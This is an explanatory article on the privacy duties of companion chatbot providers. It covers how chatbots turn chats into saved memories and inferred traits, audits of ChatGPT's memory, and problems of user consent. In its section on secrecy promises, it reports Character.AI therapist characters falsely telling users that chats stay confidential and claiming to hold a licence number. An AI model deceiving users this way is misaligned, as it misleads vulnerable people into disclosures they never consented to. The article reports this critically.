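# Privacy and data-governance duties for companion chatbots that store users' emotional and personal information

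## What companion chatbots are and what they keep about their users

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company builds, or a person uses, for an ongoing emotional relationship. It responds like a friend, partner, mentor or counsellor. An early precursor, the 1966 program ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and returning scripted lines. Modern companions run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, so they can reply to almost anything a person brings up. Unlike ELIZA, they also need a lasting record of the user to continue the relationship from one day to the next.

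The law has to settle what a company that keeps such a record may store, how it may use the record, how long it may keep it and what control it owes the user. These rules matter more when people confide in chatbots. Among US adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 39% have told it things they would not tell other people, according to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center.

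### Dedicated companions and general assistants

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, defines companion chatbots as those that developers design to foster a personal, ongoing relationship with the user. Its two leading examples are Replika and Character.AI. Replika's developer, Luka, markets it as a friend without judgement or drama, and paying users can set their relationship status with it. About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with the chatbot in 2022. Character.AI, which is built around customisable characters, had over 20 million monthly active users in 2025. Other products are closer to health care. Wysa, a chatbot for anxiety, directs users to mindfulness exercises and journaling prompts, and its maker reports more than 11 million users.

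People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as companions, although their makers did not design them for that purpose. OpenAI says it did not build ChatGPT to replace or mimic human relationships. These assistants answer in a conversational tone, many do not avoid emotional or intimate talk, and they can carry details from one chat into the next.

In the Elon survey, 83% of adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, and 8% had used Character.AI. The question covered any use, so it does not show which chatbot people confided in. But half of the same people said they talk through personal problems or feelings with AI, far more than Character.AI's 8% could account for, so much of this must happen on general assistants. Statutes define "companion" differently, and a rule that covered only products sold as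 companions would probably miss most of these conversations.

### How many people use them

Estimates run from 4% to 33%, depending on whom the researchers asked and how they put the question.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that about half use chatbots. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of all adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Use for emotional support is higher among adults under 30, 1 in 5 of whom say they get it from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

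Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the Elon survey, got a much larger number, 27% of adult internet users. They screened 4,031 people in May 2026 and counted anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes. Of those who qualified, 66% had used one to amuse themselves, but only 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 32% had used it to discuss their feelings. As shares of all adult internet users, the last two figures are about 5% and 9%, close to Pew's 4% and 10%, so the two surveys roughly agree once entertainment is excluded. Perhaps one American adult in ten discusses feelings with a chatbot, and about one in twenty uses one for company.

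Surveys of young people report higher rates of companion use but define it more loosely. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom said they had used AI as a companion. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites a nationally representative survey by the Rithm Project in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for personal and relational support. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, even though the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The figure for this age group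 does not separate companionship from other uses.

Company totals are larger still. The law-journal article *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) lists more than 40 million users for Replika and more than 25 million for Character.AI, and the Congressional Research Service cites 220 million downloads of companion apps worldwide by July 2025. These totals are a poor guide to how many people talk to a companion on a given day. But the cumulative count may matter more for privacy, because a person who confided in an app for a week and then lost interest may still have a log on its servers.

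### Five kinds of record

A conversation can leave behind several records, which differ in who can read them and in how easily anyone can remove them.

The simplest record is the chat log, the word-for-word text of what the user and the chatbot said. One respondent in the Elon survey described arguing with a boyfriend about how often to be intimate, never raising it with friends, and writing it all down for ChatGPT. The log of that chat would contain the respondent's account of the argument and the chatbot's replies, including intimate facts about the boyfriend, who may not know the log exists.

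A saved memory is a much shorter note about the user that software draws from the chat, often without being asked, and keeps for later conversations. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, quotes an example from Meta. A user asks Meta AI for breakfast ideas, the system suggests an omelette, and the user replies that they are vegan. Meta AI can store that fact and use it the next time the user wants a recipe.

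An inferred trait is a conclusion about something the user never stated. Berrick and Gray give the example of a system that infers a user is poor from the region they live in. A companion chatbot's provider has more personal information to draw on, and could infer a user's mood or attachment style from months of late-night messages. These inferences may be wrong, and the user has no obvious way to learn that anyone made them.

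Some software also checks messages for signs of danger. Wysa, for example, includes crisis detection, which has to separate worrying messages from ordinary ones. If a provider stores the result, the user's account then carries a safety label, which might read "self-harm risk: high". Like an inferred trait, this label is a judgement about the user. But the provider makes it to protect somebody, and may have a reason to keep it even when the user wants it deleted.

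Model weights, the most unusual of the five, are the numbers inside a language model that determine its replies. Training adjusts them. The Congressional Research Service notes that some developers train on their users' chats. If a developer trains its next model on a million conversations about break-ups, that model may talk about break-ups a little differently to everyone, but no weight is labelled with any one person's name. A user can delete the log of a conversation without removing its effect on the weights, which is why Berrick and Gray warn that deletion may be difficult once data has been used in training.

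### Personalisation and personality

Berrick and Gray distinguish a chatbot's personalisation from its personality, which companies tend to sell together. They define personalisation as adapting to an individual user's preferences, behaviour, history or context, and personality as the system's human-like manner, which might be friendly, terse, humorous or sceptical. Google personalised Gemini in 2025 by letting it draw on a user's search history. Anthropic's instruction to Claude that year to skip the flattery and answer directly concerned personality, and required no knowledge of the user.

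A chatbot can show a warm, funny personality to a stranger and store nothing afterwards, but personalisation requires information about the user. The user may have typed that information into a settings page, the system may have kept it from earlier chats, or software may have guessed it. Berrick and Gray therefore see personalisation as the trend that strains privacy and data protection law, and associate personality with manipulation, over-reliance and emotional dependency.

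They also acknowledge that the two overlap, and the overlap seems to be most of the appeal of companion chatbots. A warm manner encourages users to confide in the chatbot, and storing what they share makes the warmth feel meant for them in particular. A coding assistant that remembers a user's preferred programming language has no comparable pull.

### The basic terms of privacy

Much of the vocabulary comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The United States has no comprehensive federal equivalent, though at least 19 states have passed general privacy laws.

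Personal data is any information, whether fact or guess, that relates to an identifiable person. A chat under a nickname still counts if the company can connect it to an email address or a payment card. The provider is the company that runs the chatbot and decides what to store and why. European law calls it the "controller" and places most of the duties on it.

Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis before it does anything with personal data, and the law recognises six. The three that matter most for chatbots are the user's consent, the need to perform a contract with the user, and the provider's legitimate interests where the user's rights do not outweigh them. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in May 2025, and Browning lists the lack of "an appropriate legal basis" for Replika's use of personal data among the concerns behind the case.

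The Congressional Research Service distinguishes implicit consent, which a person gives just by using an app, from explicit consent, which the company has to ask for. The GDPR does not accept implicit consent. Users must agree freely and by a clear act, for a specific purpose, and with enough information to know what they are agreeing to.

Two further rules limit what a provider may do once it has a legal basis. Purpose limitation bars it from using data in ways incompatible with the purpose it collected the data for. A provider that recorded that a user was vegan to improve recipe suggestions could not simply pass that note to an insurer that wanted to set premiums. Data minimisation allows the provider to collect and keep only what its stated purpose needs, which limits a recipe app fairly tightly but may hardly limit a companion. Browning observes that companions need extensive personal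 data to work well, and that they may collect moods, voice recordings, preferences and photographs. If the stated purpose is to know the user as a friend would, it is hard to name a detail that the purpose doesn't cover. Whether minimisation limits the provider at all then depends on how narrowly the law makes it define its purpose.

A provider can use these rules to check whether it followed the correct steps, but they are less good at explaining why a particular use of information feels like a betrayal. Many privacy scholars explain this with contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, of which secrecy is only one case. Every setting has norms about who may share what information, about whom, with whom and on what terms, and a breach occurs when someone shares information against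 those norms. When a patient tells a doctor about a bout of depression, nobody minds if the doctor passes this on to a psychiatrist. Passing the same fact to the patient's employer is a serious wrong, even though the patient willingly told the doctor. Berrick and Gray describe a similar breach by software, in which an AI system working on a user's behalf includes details of the user's health in a message to a work colleague.

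Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is hard to apply to companion chatbots because it starts from settled norms, and this setting has few. Friends may gossip a little, therapists owe strict confidentiality, and shops routinely keep customer records. Someone who talks to Replika behaves as they would with a friend or therapist, while the company stores what they say much as a shop would. For new practices, Nissenbaum asks whether a flow of information serves the purposes of the setting it came from. Using a confession of loneliness to give a kinder reply the next day would easily pass that test, but using it to time a subscription offer would not.

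## How a conversation becomes a stored profile

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. If a companion chatbot asks about bad news the user shared yesterday, other software has saved that news and added it to the model's input.

Many systems condense a user's chat log into saved memories and fetch a few of them when they look useful. They avoid giving the model the entire log before every reply for reasons described in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026): models tend to lose details in the middle of a very long text, and rereading years of chat for each reply is slow and expensive.

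Software produces these notes from messages such as this invented one, which a user sends to a companion chatbot late one night: "I stopped my antidepressants after the divorce and can't sleep."

### From message to saved memory

The provider's server adds the message to the chat log, along with the time and the account it came from, and up to this point the companion works like any messaging app.

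A language model then reads the latest messages and picks out candidate facts to store. Here, these might be that the user is divorced, has stopped taking antidepressants and can't sleep. *Mem0* (2025) describes how one popular system does this. For each candidate, the software looks up the most similar stored notes and shows them to the model, which chooses one of four operations. It can add a new note, add detail to an old one, delete an old one that the new fact contradicts, or change nothing. If the store contained "User is married", the model would probably delete that note, although the user never asked it to.

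How much of a conversation is stored depends on what the developer wants to keep. *MemReader* (2026) presents a more selective design, in which the model checks whether information is complete and has long-term value, and may set it aside or ignore it. Such a model might record a user's divorce but not a sleepless night. The developer of a companion chatbot could well want the reverse, because a friend would ask about the sleepless night in the morning.

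The software stores the finished note and indexes it so that it can find the note later. To index the note, a model converts its text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things get similar numbers, so a note about insomnia and a question about feeling tired will have similar embeddings even if they share no words. The software keeps the embeddings in a vector database, which can quickly find the notes closest in meaning to any new message.

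Some systems also draw conclusions from their notes. An influential design comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment with a simulated village of 25 characters. The software scored every event in a character's day for importance. Whenever the scores of recent events totaled more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the language model wrote "reflections", or general conclusions about what had happened. The software stored these with the ordinary memories and retrieved both in the same way. When the memories concern a real person, the same step infers that person's traits.

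After one message, the companion's provider could hold these three records:

| Record | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| Chat log | 2 March, 01:14: "I stopped my antidepressants after the divorce and can't sleep", then the chatbot's reply |
| Saved memory | "User is divorced, has stopped taking antidepressants and has trouble sleeping." |
| Inferred trait | "User is coping badly with the divorce and may be depressed." |

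Each step moves further from what the user said. The saved memory makes one bad night in the log look like a lasting condition. The inferred trait may be wrong. Perhaps a doctor recommended stopping the medication because the user had recovered, and the insomnia will pass in a week.

A chatbot can also keep information from a chat after the user deletes it. OpenAI stores ChatGPT's saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a chat may not delete the memories saved from it, according to the company's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

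### How an old memory enters a new chat

Three weeks later, the same user asks for ideas for a quiet weekend trip for one. The software converts this message into an embedding as well, and ranks the stored notes to decide which ones the model should see. *Generative Agents* did the ranking with a simple formula:

score = (a × similarity) + (b × recency) + (c × importance)

The developer chooses the weights a, b and c. In the experiment, all three were 1, and each term was rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

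Similarity measures how close the note is in meaning to the new message. The software calculates it as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are largely unrelated.

The recency score favours notes that the system has retrieved lately. In the experiment, it equalled 0.995 to the power of the number of hours since the last retrieval, so it halved in just under six days. Each retrieval resets the score to 1, so a note that the system retrieves often keeps a high score.

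When the software creates a note, the language model rates its importance from 1 to 10. The instructions give brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. A note about a divorce and antidepressants would presumably score near 10, and the rating does not fall over time.

With made-up but plausible values, the ranking for the weekend trip might look like this:

| Saved memory | Similarity | Recency | Importance | Score |
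|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce, antidepressants and sleep (last used three weeks ago) | 0.35 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Prefers trains to flying (last used a week ago) | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.33 |
| Wanted a lasagne recipe (last used yesterday) | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

On similarity alone, the note about trains would rank well above the one about antidepressants, but the importance term puts the antidepressant note first, even though the question is about a holiday. The software then copies the highest-ranked notes into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The chatbot might suggest a cottage by the sea and add that the rest could help with the sleep problems the user has had since the divorce. Some users would find this thoughtful, and others would wonder what their trip had to do with their medication. Retrieving the antidepressant note also resets its recency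 to 1, so it would score 2.35 if the user immediately asked the same question again.

It is unclear how many products work like this. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) points out that companies do not publish the details of their systems. Sheverev and colleagues write that most retrieval-based memories still use the three-part score, whereas *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), another survey of the field, describes ranking by similarity alone as the most widely adopted baseline. The difference matters for companion chatbots because an importance term favours the painful disclosures that people make to them.

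### From written notes to background summaries

OpenAI has twice redesigned ChatGPT's memory since launching saved memories in April 2024. *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement, says the original version wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025, the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on the user's chat history without waiting for such an instruction. The June 2026 version builds memory from many chats at once, and users can review a summary of it.

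The background process also updates memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. This could fix one fault in the antidepressant memory by changing "has trouble sleeping" to "had trouble sleeping in March". But a process that reads many chats together can also combine that one message with twenty others into a much fuller account of the user's mental health than any single conversation contained.

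OpenAI's help page lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources alongside past chats, depending on the user's plan and region. According to the page, ChatGPT searches the history only when the context is likely to improve the answer.

### What two audits found in ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI's description of the original version suggests that users mostly chose what went into it. Two audits of real accounts found otherwise.

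For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their GDPR right to obtain a copy of their data. The copies showed each time ChatGPT saved a memory, so the researchers could match each memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users and drawn from 1,058 conversations.

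For 96% of the memories, the researchers found no storage request in the user's message. They searched for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and would have missed requests phrased differently. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same figure, 95%, from a different group of users, with a search that covered four languages and allowed for misspellings. Users therefore rarely made the decision to store a memory, though this does not mean that they objected.

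Dash and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-4o, to label what the memories contained. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it. The share that legally counts as personal data is probably far higher, since every memory was stored in an identifiable person's account. The 28% figure is better read as the share of memories with recognisably personal details, such as a name or someone's financial situation. It is still a rough estimate, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

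The model also detected special category data, such as information on health, sex life or religion, in 7% of memories. Health information appeared in the saved memories of 35% of participants. OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that it had trained ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. Yet 7% of the memories is about 144, and the researchers found only 84 requests to store anything. Even if every request had concerned something sensitive, ChatGPT would have stored about 60 sensitive memories without being asked.

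A larger share of memories, 52%, contained psychological information. This category included any wish, plan, belief or feeling, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. One entry noted that a user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas. Nearly three quarters of the psychological memories recorded desires, which covered ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14% of them, or about 7% of all memories, recorded emotions. Some of those were very personal, such as one stating that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and wanted more companionship.

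Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said, but they measured this by how much of a memory's wording also appeared in the user's history. That history included earlier memories, so an old mistake could make a new one look grounded. In a more useful test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT had stored "User likes Nirvana". Some of the low ratings were unfair because GPT-4o did not have access to files that users had uploaded.

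By this measure, most of what ChatGPT stored was correct, and about a quarter went beyond what the user had said. A wrong guess about whether a user is depressed matters more than one about whether they like Nirvana, because it could change how a companion chatbot talks to them for months.

The same researchers showed that a provider can build a profile without saved memories. They trained freely available models on about 87 examples from five users to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking. Human raters judged 78% to 84% of the resulting notes, depending on the method, to be very similar to the originals. When these models took notes on every message that might reveal something personal, the share with personal details rose from 28% to as much as 35%. Anyone who holds the chat log, including a provider that has promised to keep no memories, can therefore produce the profile later.

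### Health information in chats and in memory

Zaman and Hoque used a language model to look for personal health information in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, which 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. They found it in 21% of the conversations. Much of it was mild. In the largest group, about 40% of the conversations with health information, people gave their age, gender or job to put a health question in context.

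The researchers also examined 7,051 saved memories from 766 of the same people and report that 41% contained health information. But the model that produced this figure also gave 82% of the memories the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserved for text with no personal health information. If those scores are correct, only 18% of the memories contained health information. The true share is probably between the two figures. The higher one seems to include many memories that only recorded someone's age or job.

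High-risk material made up 3.6% of conversations and 3.6% of memories, so Zaman and Hoque's totals do not support their argument that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately kept the riskiest information. If anything, the software filtered out some sensitive health details. Among entries with health information, descriptions of symptoms fell from 16% in the chats to 4% in memory, and stigmatised conditions, which include mental illness and drug use, fell from 8% to 5%.

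In the study's examples, when ChatGPT stored a symptom, it tended to drop the fact that the symptom was temporary. One memory reads that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", with no date and no hint that it might have been a passing infection. The same pattern turns a single bad night into "has trouble sleeping". Readers cannot compare the cough memory with the original message, because the researchers had a model replace identifying details before publication.

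Both audits relied on volunteers who were able to export their chats and willing to share them. People with the most to hide probably did not volunteer, which would make the figures too low. Dash and colleagues also required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use, so their participants had given ChatGPT more to store than a casual user would. Neither group was made up of people who use ChatGPT as a companion, and the share of emotional and health memories could be considerably higher among those who do.

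Researchers may no longer be able to repeat this kind of study. Both audits examined saved memories, which OpenAI has since replaced as the default. Zaman and Hoque report that the data that users can now export does not seem to contain memory entries.

### How much of the store users can see

Researchers without exports can still question the chatbot. Jarin and colleagues did this in June and July 2026 with five products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, the only one of the five sold as a companion. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, from age and home town to illnesses and drug use, and chose unusual values that a chatbot was unlikely to guess. The invented people mentioned these details while asking for help with everyday tasks, and never asked the chatbot to remember anything.

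Next, the researchers deleted the chats but left the memory in place, and looked for the details in three ways. They checked the page where users can view stored memories, if there was one. They asked the chatbot what it remembered about them. They also asked about each detail separately. The table shows what share of the 83 details turned up.

| Product | Found by any method | On the memory page | In reply to a general question |
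|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 31% |
| Replika | about 59% | 39% | 42% |
| Copilot | 40% | none | 18% |
| Gemini | 34% | none | 17% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 6% |

The Replika total follows from the average Jarin and colleagues give for all five products. ChatGPT and Replika also kept most of the highly sensitive details. ChatGPT kept 91% of those about health.

A user who wants to know what a chatbot has stored would naturally look at the memory page or ask the chatbot, but both methods missed a lot. On average, questions about specific details revealed 21 percentage points more than the memory page did, and a user can only ask such questions about things they already suspect it has stored. OpenAI acknowledges part of this gap on its help page, which describes the current memory summary as a high-level view that may leave out details.

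Asking ChatGPT once was also not enough to find out what it had stored. The researchers counted a detail as stored if it turned up at least once, but ChatGPT answered only 35% of their individual questions correctly. Someone who asked whether it had stored information about their antidepressants could get a "no" one day and a correct answer the next.

These percentages come from tests with two invented people on free accounts, who disclosed far more in a few sessions than most real users would. ChatGPT's are especially hard to interpret because OpenAI was moving free users to its new memory system in the same weeks. The test also cannot show where an answer came from. All five products still revealed some details after the researchers deleted everything they could, so some of what looked like memory may have come from traces of the deleted chats.

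Some records would not show up in any of these audits. An export contains only what the provider chooses to include, and a chatbot can only repeat what the software puts in its prompt, so both can omit an importance score, an internal profile or a safety label. According to OpenAI's help page, the company may still use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations after a user has turned memory off. A user who wrote about stopping antidepressants has no reliable way to find out whether that message qualifies.

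### Companion designs that keep the model's own impressions

Open-source companions are easier to examine closely because anyone can read their code. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined twelve projects, including four complete companions and four assistants built from similar parts. They read the code without running it and did not study commercial products. Their results show what developers have built, but not how common each design is.

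Feng and colleagues found that the main difference was in what could become a record about the user. Miru, a companion app, stores impressions that its language model forms during conversations, including the user's emotional triggers, and the user never confirms them. The model's instructions also say that silence may signal restraint and that a long absence may signal coldness. Suppose the user in the example starts sleeping better, goes out more and does not open the app for a week. The model could mistake this recovery for a cooling of the relationship. Miru also records how users respond when it contacts them first, and the researchers found no code that shows users this record.

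Another companion, Psycheros, has a model select moments for their emotional tone and their significance to the relationship. By contrast, the assistant GAIA instructs its model to accept only the user's statements as evidence and to ignore the assistant's claims, so that it does not store its own guesses as facts. GAIA could store the divorce and the sleepless night, but it should not store "may be depressed" unless the user said it.

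Companions do not have to store guesses about their users. One called N.E.K.O keeps only conversations in which the user took part, and it records the user's corrections. Developers can therefore give a companion a long memory and still separate what the user said from what the model concluded. Users cannot tell from the conversation whether a companion does this, because its replies sound equally warm and familiar either way.

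People may also value behavior that looks worrying in the code. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One had mentioned to her companion her regret about a school she never attended. Later, a timer started the companion without any message from her, and it looked up the school's website. She said she was really moved, because she had only mentioned the school in passing. Technically, the same thing happened when the antidepressants turned up in a holiday plan.

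The projects also handle old memories differently. GAIA and a companion called pulse keep outdated facts alongside current ones, so "User is married" could remain in storage after a divorce. Leon, an assistant, first marks a memory as deleted, then removes it permanently after a set period.

Ombre Brain, a memory component for companion chatbots, imitates human forgetting. It gives each memory an importance score and emotional ratings, and lets it fade unless it is important, intense or often recalled. It moves faded memories to an archive instead of erasing them. The note about the antidepressants would be among the last to fade. Once the companion stopped mentioning it, the user might reasonably assume it had been deleted, but it would still be in the archive.

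## Why people confide in chatbots and whether their consent is informed

The user who wrote about stopping antidepressants had accepted the provider's terms when opening the account, probably months earlier and without expecting to share anything so personal. Many providers treat that agreement as permission to store the message, summarise it and draw conclusions from it. How far this agreement counts as informed consent depends on why people confide so much and what they think happens to that information afterwards.

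### How disclosure deepens

Chatbots are easy to confide in because they reply at any hour and have no connection to the user's friends. In February 2025, Chiu and Foote (2026) began interviewing 15 people aged 18 to 44 who used companion chatbots, most often Replika. Several were more willing to seek support from the chatbot than from people they knew. One said it was easier because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you".

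Participants shared more personal information over time. One started with basic facts and opened up as the chatbot came to seem more human. Others felt heard partly because the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and four people shared more than they had intended. Participants also disclosed things on purpose because they expected better conversations and more support in return.

A warm reply that mentions last week's bad news makes the user feel closer to the chatbot. A user who feels closer says more, which gives the software more to draw on for its next reply. Once the chatbot has stored the news of a divorce, for example, it can ask how the first weekend alone went and store the answer too. This loop also changes what users fear. Several of Chiu and Foote's participants worried more that the company would lose their data than that it would collect too much.

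Participants said they were more guarded with general assistants, and one compared ChatGPT to a very intelligent box. But people confide in general assistants on a large scale, and memory may be part of the reason. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study of 18 people in China, participants said that the sense of companionship from a chatbot's memory often outweighed their privacy concerns. A Dutch survey of about 1,100 people aged 16 to 34 found that 23% of AI users sometimes told a chatbot more than they told the person closest to them. SOMI, a campaign group that is challenging Snapchat's owner over its chatbot, reports the survey in its article *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend*.

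None of this proves that human-like design causes people to disclose more. People who already want to confide may choose companion apps to do so, and then describe them as human. An experiment could separate these explanations, but laboratory studies have mostly compared different kinds of listener. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) uses recordings from three experiments, the largest with 61 people, in which each volunteer answered personal questions from a human, a humanoid robot and a smart speaker. Each listener asked only one or two questions, so the design cannot capture a loop that takes months. The robot and the speaker also differ in much more than their manner.

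The interviews also suggest that the effect could be the opposite. Interviewees liked the chatbot partly because it was not a person and could not judge them or gossip. A companion that seemed fully human might bring back the embarrassment that led people to confide in a chatbot. The most useful experiment would give people the same companion for several months, with memory and warmth switched on for some and off for others.

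### How worries change during a relationship

*Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) examines 2,909 posts from 79 Reddit forums about companion apps, written between November 2024 and November 2025. The team used ChatGPT to help sort the posts by relevance, and a researcher checked the results. The team then grouped users' privacy concerns by the stage of use at which they mattered most.

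At first, users objected to requests that seemed excessive, such as an identity document or a selfie to prove their age. One was put off by a request to link a personal email account, which made the companion seem like a general data collector. Later, users began to think of their chats as something like a diary, and they found it much more upsetting that staff might read them or that the company might train a model on them. One person compared stored memories to having surveillance at home while talking to friends.

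Users also struggled to understand what the apps were doing. One could not reconcile the privacy shield symbol in an app with its explanation in the privacy notice. The last group of concerns was about leaving the apps. One user repeatedly asked a companion to stop saving memories about trauma and social anxiety, and eventually deleted the whole account. Another kept receiving notifications from a chat they had already cleared and archived.

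Azam and colleagues searched for terms such as "privacy" and "delete account", so the posts they found came largely from people who were already thinking about privacy. The study therefore cannot show how common these worries are among users in general. It is most useful on the timing of consent. Someone might join an app to play with a fictional character and, a year later, use it to get through panic attacks. The record is then far more sensitive, but the user may have agreed to its collection only once, at the beginning.

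### What users believe about memory and storage

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for a study presented at CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference. Participants saw ChatGPT's memory as unforgetting, detailed, accurate and unemotional, and thought it helped to build a relationship, as human memory does. Most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it remembered about them.

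The audits of ChatGPT found that it stored guesses as well as facts and often failed to recall details on request, which contradicts the belief that its memory is accurate. A person who expects an exact, neutral record might willingly let a company keep their words without considering that it could also keep guesses about them.

Many users know even less about what happens outside the chat. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. They asked respondents whether companies could use people's data to improve their models and whether users could opt out.

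| What UK users knew in mid-2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Knew that their data could be used to improve a model | 36% |
| Did not know this | 54% |
| Believed that their data was not used this way | 10% |
| Knew that they could opt out | 14% |

Awareness may have risen since then, but people also misjudge what they have disclosed. In the same survey, 37% of those who used chatbots in their free time said they never entered sensitive information. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who asks what to do about their depression may not think of the question as sensitive data.

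Even users who know a company stores their chats may not see how that could hurt them. In the small study *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (2024), 11 participants mentioned that chatbots store and use data, but only four mentioned leaks. One participant thought someone who got hold of the messages could identify the writer, but was not sure the information could do any harm.

Users can be wary as well as naive, though. One of Chiu and Foote's participants was sure that the company would keep a copy of a chat after the user deleted it. That suspicion has some basis, because ChatGPT's saved memories can outlast the chats they came from. Another participant thought that text, unlike a photograph of a face, could not really be traced to its author. But a year of messages about a job, a town and a divorce could identify someone even without account details.

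### When the chatbot promises secrecy

Some users ask the chatbot itself whether the conversation is private, and the answer can be false. In June 2025, 22 advocacy groups asked state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. Their complaint, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), describes a test of a Character.AI therapist character with over 46 million recorded interactions. When the tester asked whether private information would stay confidential, the chatbot replied, "Anything you share with me is confidential," with an exception for subpoenas and other legal process. Yet Character.AI's policies allowed it to use chats for purposes including product development and marketing.

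The exception for subpoenas probably made the answer more convincing, since real therapists give similar warnings. A character can make this kind of false claim even if its creator is honest. The testers also built their own "trauma therapist" and stated in its description that it had no licence, but it told them it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a licence number.

During tests by the Consumer Federation of America and the US PIRG Education Fund, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist said: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The company has since put users' private conversations up for sale. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia quoted the chatbot's promise in an October 2026 bankruptcy court filing, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). *No license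 required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), the two groups' report on five of the site's therapist characters, reproduces other replies that invite confidence in its opening pages, including "You can trust me" and "I've lived pieces of this too".

A promise like this can mislead users even when the privacy policy is accurate. They may have seen a link to the policy once, when signing up, but the promise answers their exact question just as they are deciding whether to say more. Chiu and Foote found that people often trusted their companion while doubting the company behind it, so users may believe the companion's reassurance over the company's policy. A user who has read both might even think the promise is a special rule for therapy chats.

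A person can understand that a chatbot therapist is software and still believe that nobody else will read the conversation. Providers can reply that users know these characters are fictional. Both platforms displayed some warnings that the user was talking to an AI, but those warnings don't cover who can read the conversation.

Campaigners ran the tests by deliberately seeking out therapist characters, so the results do not show how often chatbots make such promises to ordinary users. However rare these promises are, a user who disclosed something because a chatbot answered a direct question falsely did not give informed consent. A correct statement on another page does not change this, because the user still believed the false answer.

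### Is the consent understood, free and specific?

Companion chatbots make it difficult to meet European law's requirements that consent be informed, free and specific.

Most of the UK users did not know that companies could train models on their chats, so they failed a basic version of the first test. Reading the policies more carefully would only partly help, because some are vague. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the policies and terms of six romantic AI platforms, three Western and three Chinese. One of them, Nomi, described the data it collects as what users "directly provide to us" or generate by using the service, without naming categories. Italy's regulator also found fault with Replika's privacy notice. Even with a perfectly clear notice, new users could not know what they will confide in a year's time or what a model will infer from it.

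Whether consent is free depends on what the user would lose by refusing. A new user who dislikes the terms can close the app and lose almost nothing, but after a year, leaving could mean giving up a companion that has their whole history. One Reddit user in Azam and colleagues' study planned to leave if the app demanded identification, despite being "very addicted", though others with the same attachment presumably stayed.

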